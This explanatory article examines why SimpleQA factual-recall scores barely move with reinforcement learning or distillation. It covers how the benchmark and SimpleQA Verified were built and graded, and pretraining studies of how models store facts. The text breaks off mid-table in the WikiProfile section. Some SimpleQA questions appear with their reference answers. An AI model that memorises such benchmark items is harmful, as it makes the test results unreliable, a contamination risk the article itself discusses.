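# Why SimpleQA and other factual recall benchmarks do not improve through reinforcement learning or distillation alone

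## SimpleQA and the claim about it

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in October 2024. A language model has to answer from memory, without a search engine or reference text, and each question has a single short answer such as a name, a date or a number. Developers use the test, or a revised version called SimpleQA Verified, to measure parametric knowledge, the facts a model can produce using only its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

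SimpleQA scores often don't rise with scores in mathematics and programming. Developers have greatly raised mathematics and programming scores by training models further with rewards for correct solutions, but this training can leave scores on a short factual quiz almost unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clear example. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, runs in three modes, which differ in how much text it generates before its final answer (its "thinking"). The table compares its results, in percent, on SimpleQA Verified and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

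| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | Mathematics tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, after the first stage of training | 55.2 | no figure |
| Finished model, no thinking | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| Finished model, "High" thinking | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| Finished model, "Max" thinking | 57.9 | 95.2 |

Going from no thinking to High thinking triples the mathematics score but adds only about one point to the factual score. Max thinking adds almost another 12 points to the factual score, which leaves it only 2.7 points above the base model. The drop from the base model's 55.2 in the first row to the finished model's 45.0 does not prove that the later training erased anything, because DeepSeek tested the two models under different conditions. It gave the base model 25 worked examples in the prompt and counted exact matches.

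*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, reported a similar pattern in the first results. OpenAI's o1 models were its first trained to think before answering. Of the small models, o1-mini answered 8.1% of the questions correctly, against 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini, which did not have that training. Of the larger models, o1-preview scored 42.7%, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. The larger models scored about 30 to 35 points higher than the small ones, while the models trained to think differed by less than 5 points from those of similar size without that training. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) attributed the small models' low scores to "less world knowledge".

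According to a common argument, a model learns its facts in pretraining, and the later stages of training teach it to use those facts but add few new ones, if any. On this view, if a new model scores higher on SimpleQA, its developer must have done a bigger or better pretraining run. Whether the argument is right depends on what SimpleQA measures, what each stage of training does, and which of several claims people mean by it.

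### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions. Each question had to have one indisputable answer. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because the answer could be Chicago or a law firm, and had to ask for the city or the company instead. The answer could not change over time and had to be available by the end of 2023, and the trainer had to link to a web page that supported it. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (October 23, 2018).

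The questions also had to be hard. The trainer graded answers to each question from four OpenAI models and had to write a different question if none was wrong. For most of the work, all four were GPT-4 models from various dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to add some easier questions and help distinguish between small models.

This selection explains the low scores of 2024. OpenAI had removed the questions that its own models handled well, so a score of 40% on SimpleQA does not mean that a model would get only 40% of ordinary factual questions right. To check whether the remaining questions were hard only for GPT-4, Wei and colleagues also tested models from a rival company, Anthropic. Those models did poorly too, and the best of them scored 28.9%.

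However, a question could enter SimpleQA even if three of the four models had answered it correctly. The test can therefore include facts that a model produces on one attempt and misses on the next, not just facts that GPT-4 lacked. Most of the facts are not hard to find either, since Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so many of the wrong answers must concern pages that the model has already processed.

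To check the answers, OpenAI had a second trainer answer each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and dropped the question if the two disagreed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and matched the agreed answers 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues reviewed the mismatches by hand and traced about half of them to mistakes by the third trainer or the automatic grader. The rest, 2.8% of the sample, came from problems with the questions themselves, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. The paper estimates the error rate of the whole test at around 3%, so even a model with perfect memory would probably score somewhat below 100%.

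### Grades and scores

Another language model, given the question and the reference answer, grades each response as *correct*, *incorrect* or *not attempted*. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it leaves the answer out without contradicting it, as "I don't know" does. For example, Wout Weghorst is the answer to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, so "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

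Let *c* be the number of correct responses, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Two simple measures follow:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- accuracy on attempted questions = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The F-score combines them. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers, and with a little algebra it comes to

- F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

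In the denominator of the F-score, a wrong answer counts twice as much as a refusal. For example, suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A attempts all of them and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. Both have an accuracy of 40%. On attempted questions, A is still at 40%, while B is at 40/60, or about 67%. A's F-score is 80/(80 + 120) = 40%, and B's is 80/(80 + 40 + 40) = 50%. B's F-score is higher only because it gave fewer wrong answers, but a reader who sees only the F-scores could easily mistake the gap for a difference in knowledge.

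*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) reports one such pair. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both had an accuracy of 10.2%, but GPT-5 Nano attempted 42% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite attempted 84%. Their F-scores were 14.4% and 11.1%, respectively.

The F-score also rewards some guessing. If a model replaces a refusal with a guess that has probability *p* of being right, the numerator grows by 2*p* on average and the denominator grows by 1, so the expected score rises whenever *p* is greater than half the current F-score. For model B, that means any guess with a better than 25% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues give a higher threshold, warning that a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than half sure of an answer. They offer a cleaner alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and a fixed penalty for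 an error. With a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the models they tested came near that.

Of these measures, plain accuracy most directly shows which facts a model holds, although it also drops when a model declines questions it could have answered. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the revised test independently, reports plain accuracy. Since August 2026 it has told models to guess, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page.

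### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues at Google found several faults in the original test. Many questions were near-copies of one another, probably because trainers who found a productive type of question kept reusing it. For example, 119 questions ask about the founding of municipalities in Colombia. Dates made up a third of all answers. A model could therefore gain points by being good at the kinds of questions a few trainers favored. Some reference answers were also wrong or relied on conflicting sources.

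They cut the test down in stages.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 |
| Near-duplicates out, by similarity of meaning | 2,871 |
| Near-duplicates out, by shared words | 2,664 |
| Questions out whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Topics and types of answer balanced | 1,218 |
| Conflicting sources settled, answers other than numbers | 1,117 |
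| Conflicting sources settled, numbers | 1,073 |
| Easiest questions out | 1,000 |

In the last step, Haas and colleagues kept the 1,000 hardest questions by discarding ones that leading models all answered correctly. Removing faulty questions had made the test easier, raising the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, from 55.1% on the original to 58.4%. They wanted to leave developers as much room for improvement as before, and the cut brought Gemini 2.5 Pro back to 55.6%.

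Some of the earlier cuts also favored hard questions. When several questions shared a source page, the researchers preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. The questions in SimpleQA Verified were therefore selected against particular models twice, first by OpenAI and then by Google, which probably lowers the scores of those models and their close relatives by a few points. GPT-4o, which was used in the filtering, has an F-score 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of small gaps between an older model and a newer one.

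Haas and colleagues also changed how numbers are graded. The original instructions required a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure. The new version gives each numerical answer an acceptable range, so an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers is marked correct when the reference answer is 8,282.

They also labelled the questions by type. Only 3.7% need any reasoning, such as finding the difference between two dates, and 7.3% need more than one step, such as a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife. For nearly all the others, a model only has to recall the fact. With search tools, models score close to 100%, so the test measures parametric knowledge only when the tools are off.

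### The stages of training

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. At every position, training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens this way. A model can predict the words after "the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award went to" well only by storing the name in its weights, and this is how it learns facts. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had little practice at answering questions.

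Everything after pretraining is post-training. It commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people or other models supply example prompts with good answers and the model learns to reproduce the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but from far less text, and the main purpose is to teach it how to respond.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, scoring can simply mean comparing the final number with the known solution. The model is not given a text to copy, which is the main reason to doubt that RL can teach it a fact it has not already been trained on.

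*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student may simply imitate text that the teacher has written. It may also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picks. DeepSeek uses a variant with the name on-policy distillation, in which the student does the writing and the teachers supply their probabilities for each token of the student's text. The training then minimises

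Σ *w*ᵢ · D(student ‖ teacher *i*)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from those of teacher *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that teacher. For DeepSeek-V4 the company first made more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each by fine-tuning and then RL, and afterwards distilled them into a single model. The post-training behind the opening table thus contained both of the ingredients that the argument about SimpleQA names.

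The argument assumes that a model goes through pretraining first and RL later. This order is a convention. *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, applied RL to a model at intermediate points of its pretraining and found that it was effective very early. Still, almost every model in comparisons of SimpleQA scores was trained in the conventional order.

### Three claims

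DeepSeek holds a cautious version of the argument. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, the company lists knowledge scores for the base model but omits them from the main comparison of finished models, on the ground that such performance is "largely determined by pretraining". The word "largely" allows for other factors, and the same report includes SimpleQA Verified among eight tests whose average rises from 67.1% to 76.3% with longer reasoning.

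People who make the argument without such a qualifier may mean any of three things:

- (a) Post-training adds no facts to the weights.
- (b) Post-training does not raise the score on a test such as SimpleQA.
- (c) A higher score shows that a model has had more or better pretraining.

(b) does not follow from (a), because a model can contain a fact and still fail to recall it. For example, a base model's weights might contain the answers to 60 of 100 questions, while the model gives only 45 of them when asked. If post-training gets it to give 55, the score rises by 10 points even though the weights contain no new facts.

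DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that gaps of this size occur. Its three modes use the same weights, produced by the final distillation, so they have the same stored facts. Yet the model scores 45.0% on SimpleQA Verified without thinking and 57.9% in the mode that thinks the most. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash goes from 23.1% to 34.1%. These gains come from thinking at length, which both models learned in post-training.

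These figures also show that "does not raise the score" means little unless the test conditions are specified. The finished DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores ten points below its base model's 55.2% in one mode and almost three points above it in another. A fair test of (b) would ask the same model the same questions before and after post-training, with the same prompt and thinking budget.

A flat score would not prove (a) either, because a model might learn some facts in post-training and lose as many others, or learn facts that SimpleQA does not cover.

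Claim (c) needs more support because it infers a cause from a result, usually across models from different companies. Even if (a) and (b) were always true, a score could still rise because the tester left a search tool on, graded more leniently or told the model to guess. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Epoch AI suspects this happened with SimpleQA and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A leak during pretraining is a particular problem for (c), because the higher score would come from pretraining even though the pretraining was no better.

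"More or better pretraining" also covers several things. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on nearly the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but their base models score 30.1% and 55.2%. The most likely cause, and the one DeepSeek gives, is that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model was trained on more or cleaner text.

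GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, did the most to make (c) plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described two ways of improving a model, scaling up pretraining and teaching it to reason, and presented GPT-4.5 as a product of the first. The model scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, against 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But on a competition mathematics exam, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 87.3%. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, estimated without official figures that the model had taken about ten times as much computation as GPT-4.

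This fits (c) well but cannot establish it, because the three models differ in size and in much else, and OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up post-training for GPT-4.5 along with pretraining. According to the same article, the research institute Ai2 still hoped to improve its models' knowledge of the world through post-training, and was about to add SimpleQA to the tests it uses to guide that work. That plan makes sense only if (b) is false, or at least not yet settled.

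## How pretraining stores facts, and how many fit

The common argument about SimpleQA assumes that facts enter a model's weights during pretraining through repeated exposures, meaning appearances of a fact in the training text. Exposures to real facts are hard to count because the training text runs to trillions of tokens and states the same fact in many different ways. Researchers therefore often invent facts, insert them into the training text a fixed number of times, and measure what the model retains.

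### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with OLMo, an open model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining from saved versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights) and inserted the passages into the normal training text. Forty passages appeared ten times verbatim, 100 weight updates apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once. Each update used a batch of about 4 million tokens.

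To track learning, Chang and colleagues prepared 1,800 test sentences and recorded the log probability the model gave to each correct ending after every update. Some sentences copied the passage, others paraphrased it, and the rest required the model to combine several statements from it.

The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then partly fell back, so the next rise started from a higher level. The rise was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. In an invented example, if each exposure adds 0.2 to the natural logarithm of an answer's probability and nothing fades in between, an answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 31 exposures to reach 1 in 2.

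In practice a lot fades. Let *R* be the share of the accumulated gain that remains after the last exposure. As further training goes from *t*₁ to *t*₂ tokens, *R* changes by roughly

Δ*R* ≈ −*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

For copied sentences, *a* in the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining was 0.25 when the passages had appeared in identical form and 0.21 when they had been paraphrased. Each tenfold increase in further training thus removes a fifth to a quarter of the original gain. The paper calls this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. The measurements stop after about 6 billion tokens, when roughly 30% of the gain remains according to the fitted lines.

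Chang and colleagues extended these lines to the point where none of the gain is left. For the larger model, that point lies between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test and the stage of pretraining. They suggest a "learnability threshold": if a fact's appearances are further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. This would explain why models do badly on obscure facts, but it remains a hypothesis. The extrapolation goes more than ten times beyond the data, and the experiment measured only probabilities, not whether the model could give the facts as answers.

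The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model did, but a version that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had processed 170 billion. More pretraining text therefore doesn't seem to make a model learn facts faster. Chang and colleagues think it helps by bringing more facts above the threshold.

### Learning to look facts up

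A model also has to learn how to retrieve facts about individuals. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed small models from the start of training to see when this happens. They adapted invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Each person has a unique name and six attributes, including a date of birth, a university and an employer, and a program writes the biographies from sentence templates. Zucchet and colleagues tested each model with templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

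Learning went through three phases. In a short first phase, the model learned which universities, employers and dates occur in the data and how common each one is. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible from these statistics alone, without any knowledge of individuals. The model began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

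Earlier research had shown roughly how a trained model looks up such a fact. An early attention layer (attention moves information between positions in the text) gathers the tokens of the name into one representation. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use that representation as a key to retrieve stored information about the person. A late attention layer then picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model builds this lookup system during the plateau. They tested this by taking the attention patterns of one model at different points in its training and imposing them on a new model from the start of its training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

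Real text mentions some people far more often than others. When Zucchet and colleagues made their training data uneven, the plateau became shorter, probably because the model could build its lookup system on the frequent names and then use it for everyone. But the model saw the rare people less often and learned their attributes more slowly. So a model can use one lookup system for all its facts, but it still needs exposure to each fact. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model had stored about the old ones.

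### Why the wording has to vary

A model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer most questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always with the same six sentences in the same order, until it could reproduce the biographies almost without error. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. It answered 9.7% of those questions correctly, and most of its correct answers were dates of birth, the attribute that always followed the name. A larger model and more training did not solve the problem.

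Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It was 41% when the five differed only in wording, and 70% when they differed only in sentence order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier reading the state just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. Just before the employer's name, accuracy was almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birthday and university, so a question that gave only the person's name could not retrieve it. With five varied biographies per person, classifiers could read nearly all the attributes right after the name.

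The model also answered more questions about people with only one biography when the data included "celebrities" with many varied biographies. Mixing question-and-answer pairs into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. For rare but important facts, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting the text several times before pretraining, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late.

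### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) took up the question of how much fits in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. An employer drawn at random from a list of 263 takes log₂ 263, or about 8.0 bits. A date of birth drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16.0. The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. Added up, with one bit for gender, the attributes of one person come to

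log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The names take some further bits, since the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data.

A model usually knows a fact only partially, so the researchers subtract its remaining uncertainty. If it gives the correct employer a probability of 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored about 7.0 of the 8.0 bits. If it gives all 263 employers equal probability, it has stored none. Dividing the total bits stored by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

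Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on varied biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models given the most facts for their size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Network depth and width made little difference. Models with spare capacity learned nearly all the facts. Fine-tuning on questions about half the people confirmed that the models could also answer questions about most of the rest.

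Capacity depends heavily on the number of exposures. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This reduced the capacity for useful facts with 100 exposures by up to a further factor of 20. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. The loss therefore comes from large numbers of rarely repeated facts, which are common on ordinary web pages. Adding a special token before every useful biography, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

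The figure of 2 bits per parameter is a result for one kind of data, and other experiments have given different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 for small models that had to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from their factual scores, uses a range of 2 to 4.

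### How many facts fit in 8 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Suppose that a fact takes 30 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about a billion. That is generous for a date and reasonable for an unusual name. The ceiling is then

16,000,000,000 / 30 ≈ 533 million facts

The table shows how this ceiling changes under the other conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

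| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts of 30 bits in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 533 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 267 million |
| 100 exposures, 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 133 million |
| 100 exposures, 7/8 junk, no marking | 0.05 | 13 million |

Storing all 4,326 SimpleQA answers would take about 130,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. That is the capacity of 65,000 parameters, less than 0.001% of the model's total. Even under the worst conditions in the table, the model has room for about 3,000 times as many facts as the test contains.

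SimpleQA is hard because its 4,326 questions are a sample from a very large pool of similarly obscure facts. A model that has not seen the test can do well only by storing a large part of that pool. The pool's size is unknown, but suppose it is a billion facts. Each additional percentage point on the test then requires storing about 10 million more facts, or 300 million bits, and an 8-billion-parameter model could score at most about 53%, even if it stored nothing else. If the questions leak into the training data, the model needs to store only those 4,326 facts, or 16 kilobytes.

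Lack of capacity is probably not the main reason large models fail to recall facts. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, for a nominal capacity more than 200 times as large. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments that design reduced capacity by at most a factor of 1.5. Yet its base model missed almost half of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, even though Wikipedia covers most of the facts in the original SimpleQA.

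The estimate for Wikipedia is rough, and DeepSeek's model also has to store programming languages, many human languages and much else. But the gap is so wide that too few exposures seems a better explanation than too little space. A larger model can also help make up for too few exposures, since Chang and colleagues found that it gains more from each one.

### How often a fact has to appear

Experiments give a rough idea of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of pretraining with low-precision numbers, models rarely learned invented facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures, and facts embedded in natural text needed more. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) injected invented facts into the pretraining of models with 360 million parameters and tested them with multiple-choice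 questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures, then more slowly, and levelled off at around 1,000.

These numbers do not apply directly to a commercial model, partly because the spacing of mentions matters as well as their count. Suppose the gain from a mention disappears after 100 billion tokens, which is within the range Chang and colleagues projected. In a training run of 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, a fact would need about 330 evenly spaced mentions to stay above the threshold. Nobody has measured the threshold for a model of that size, and a larger model may need fewer mentions. But a fact that appears on a single Wikipedia page and in few other places could easily have too few.

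With real facts, researchers have to rely on correlations. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia-12B's accuracy on questions with how often the subject of each question appears in the model's training data, which is public. Accuracy rose with the frequency of both the subject and the name the question used for it. A model may therefore miss a question about a well-known person if the question uses a less common form of the name.

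Such counts probably overstate how many exposures a model needs, because a page can mention a person without stating the fact in question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this as a reason learning looks slower in natural text than in controlled experiments.

How often a fact appears in the training data only partly determines whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through pretraining, found a gain of 8% among some facts with 1 to 10 mentions and a loss of 5.2% among some with more than 1,000. Models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining.

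Past exposure also affects what a model can learn later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on updated facts. The models learned updates about frequently mentioned subjects, at least for a while, but learned little about rare subjects and nothing about some of them. This was true even of OLMo, whose new text came from the same source as its original pretraining text.

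### A law for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in a single formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. *P* is the number of parameters, and *S* is the amount of training text about a topic. The researchers could not inspect the models' training text, so for *S* they used the number of scholarly works whose title or abstract matches the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. This count ranges from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

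Each model had to give ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. An automatic system looked up each reference and scored its title, authors, year, venue and identifier, subtracting points for details that contradicted the real publication. The quality score is this result multiplied by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic. Human reviewers agreed with the system on whether a reference was real in 94.4% of cases, and the system never accepted an invented one.

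The best fit to the 384 combinations of model and topic was α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. These constants give sensible results only if *P* is in billions. The table shows the formula's predictions for three model sizes. The middle column is for a hypothetical topic with 10,000 works.

| Parameters | 32 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
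| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Near the middle of the curve, having ten times as many parameters adds about 35 points out of 100, while having ten times as many works on a topic adds about 11. Making a model ten times larger therefore has the same predicted effect as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,650.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality (*R*² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds almost 18 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not among the 16 models, so its scores are a small check on the formula. The formula predicts 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout for a model of its size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 and 0.43. The shortfall on the rare topic fits the paper's finding that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models of the same total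 size.

Larger models also recalled more obscure publications. The real references that Llama 3.1 8B produced had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But progress on rare topics requires many more parameters. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The constants printed in the paper give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is rough, but either figure is more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

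This law concerns references and can't be used to predict SimpleQA scores. A model that may list any ten publications can choose the ones it remembers best, whereas each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. Academic references may also be unusually common in training text. *S* has a weakness too, because a topic with more publications has more facts to remember as well as more repetition of the main ones. The study is also observational, so the better-documented topics and the larger models could differ from the rest in other ways. Smith and colleagues say that only controlled pretraining experiments could show that frequency is the cause.

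The general pattern nevertheless agrees with the experiments on invented facts. It also supports the premise that recall depends mostly on pretraining, because a developer fixes the number of parameters and most of the text before post-training begins. However, the formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Models of equal size but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23, and one of the paper's examples compares Llama 405B with a fine-tuned version of it. Those two had the same pretraining, so the difference between them must have arisen after it.

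## What it means for a model to know a fact

A factual score depends on whether a model encoded a fact in pretraining, and also on whether it recalls, recognises and states that fact. Researchers can test these four things separately, but the score combines them. The examples in the table are about the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

| The model … | Test | Example |
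|---|---|---|
| encodes the fact | Supply text like that in which the model learned the fact, cut off just before the answer | An encyclopedia article that stops after "Oasis played their first gig at the" |
| recalls it | Ask a plain question, with no options and no background text | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" |
| recognises it | Offer the right answer among wrong ones | The same question with four clubs to choose from |
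| states it | Ask once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to guess | A model that declines the first time and names the Boardwalk the second time has probably withheld the fact |

SimpleQA tests recall and statement together. A model gets the point only if it finds the answer without help and then gives it.

Researchers disagree about which of these tests shows that a model knows a fact. According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), many studies have counted a fact as known if the model correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". A stricter standard would require correct answers to every paraphrase, and an even stricter one would also require the model to know related facts. For example, it is odd to say that a model knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. A survey in the paper found that philosophers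 and computer scientists prefer different definitions.

Zucchet and colleagues reserve "knowledge" for information that a model can use regardless of the form it took in training, and call the ability to repeat a particular sentence "memorisation". By that standard, a model can encode a fact without knowing it. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but not answer questions about them.

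### The WikiProfile study

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens with real facts by testing encoding, recall and recognition on the same facts. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but cannot access. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts.

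The researchers started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other items that the preceding text determines uniquely but does not make easy to guess. It then wrote questions about them and used Google Search to discard any questions with more than one possible answer. The researchers then reviewed 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

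Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

- Two questions test encoding. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same background and then asks for the bassist's name.
- Four questions test recall, without the background. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday words. Two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band.
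- Four questions test recognition. They repeat the recall questions with four options each.

A model answers every question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, its grade on the question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The model encodes the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues always turn thinking off for the encoding questions so that the model cannot work out the answer. They ask the recall questions both with and without thinking.

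WikiProfile excludes refusals from its grade, so it measures whether a model can recall a fact rather than whether it normally states it. A model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a grade of 1, whereas SimpleQA would usually record the question as not attempted.

The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

- *direct recall*: encoded, and known without thinking
- *recall with thinking*: encoded, but known only with thinking
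- *recall failure*: encoded, but not known even with thinking
- *encoding failure*: neither encoded nor known
- *inference without encoding*: not encoded, but known with thinking

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
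|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
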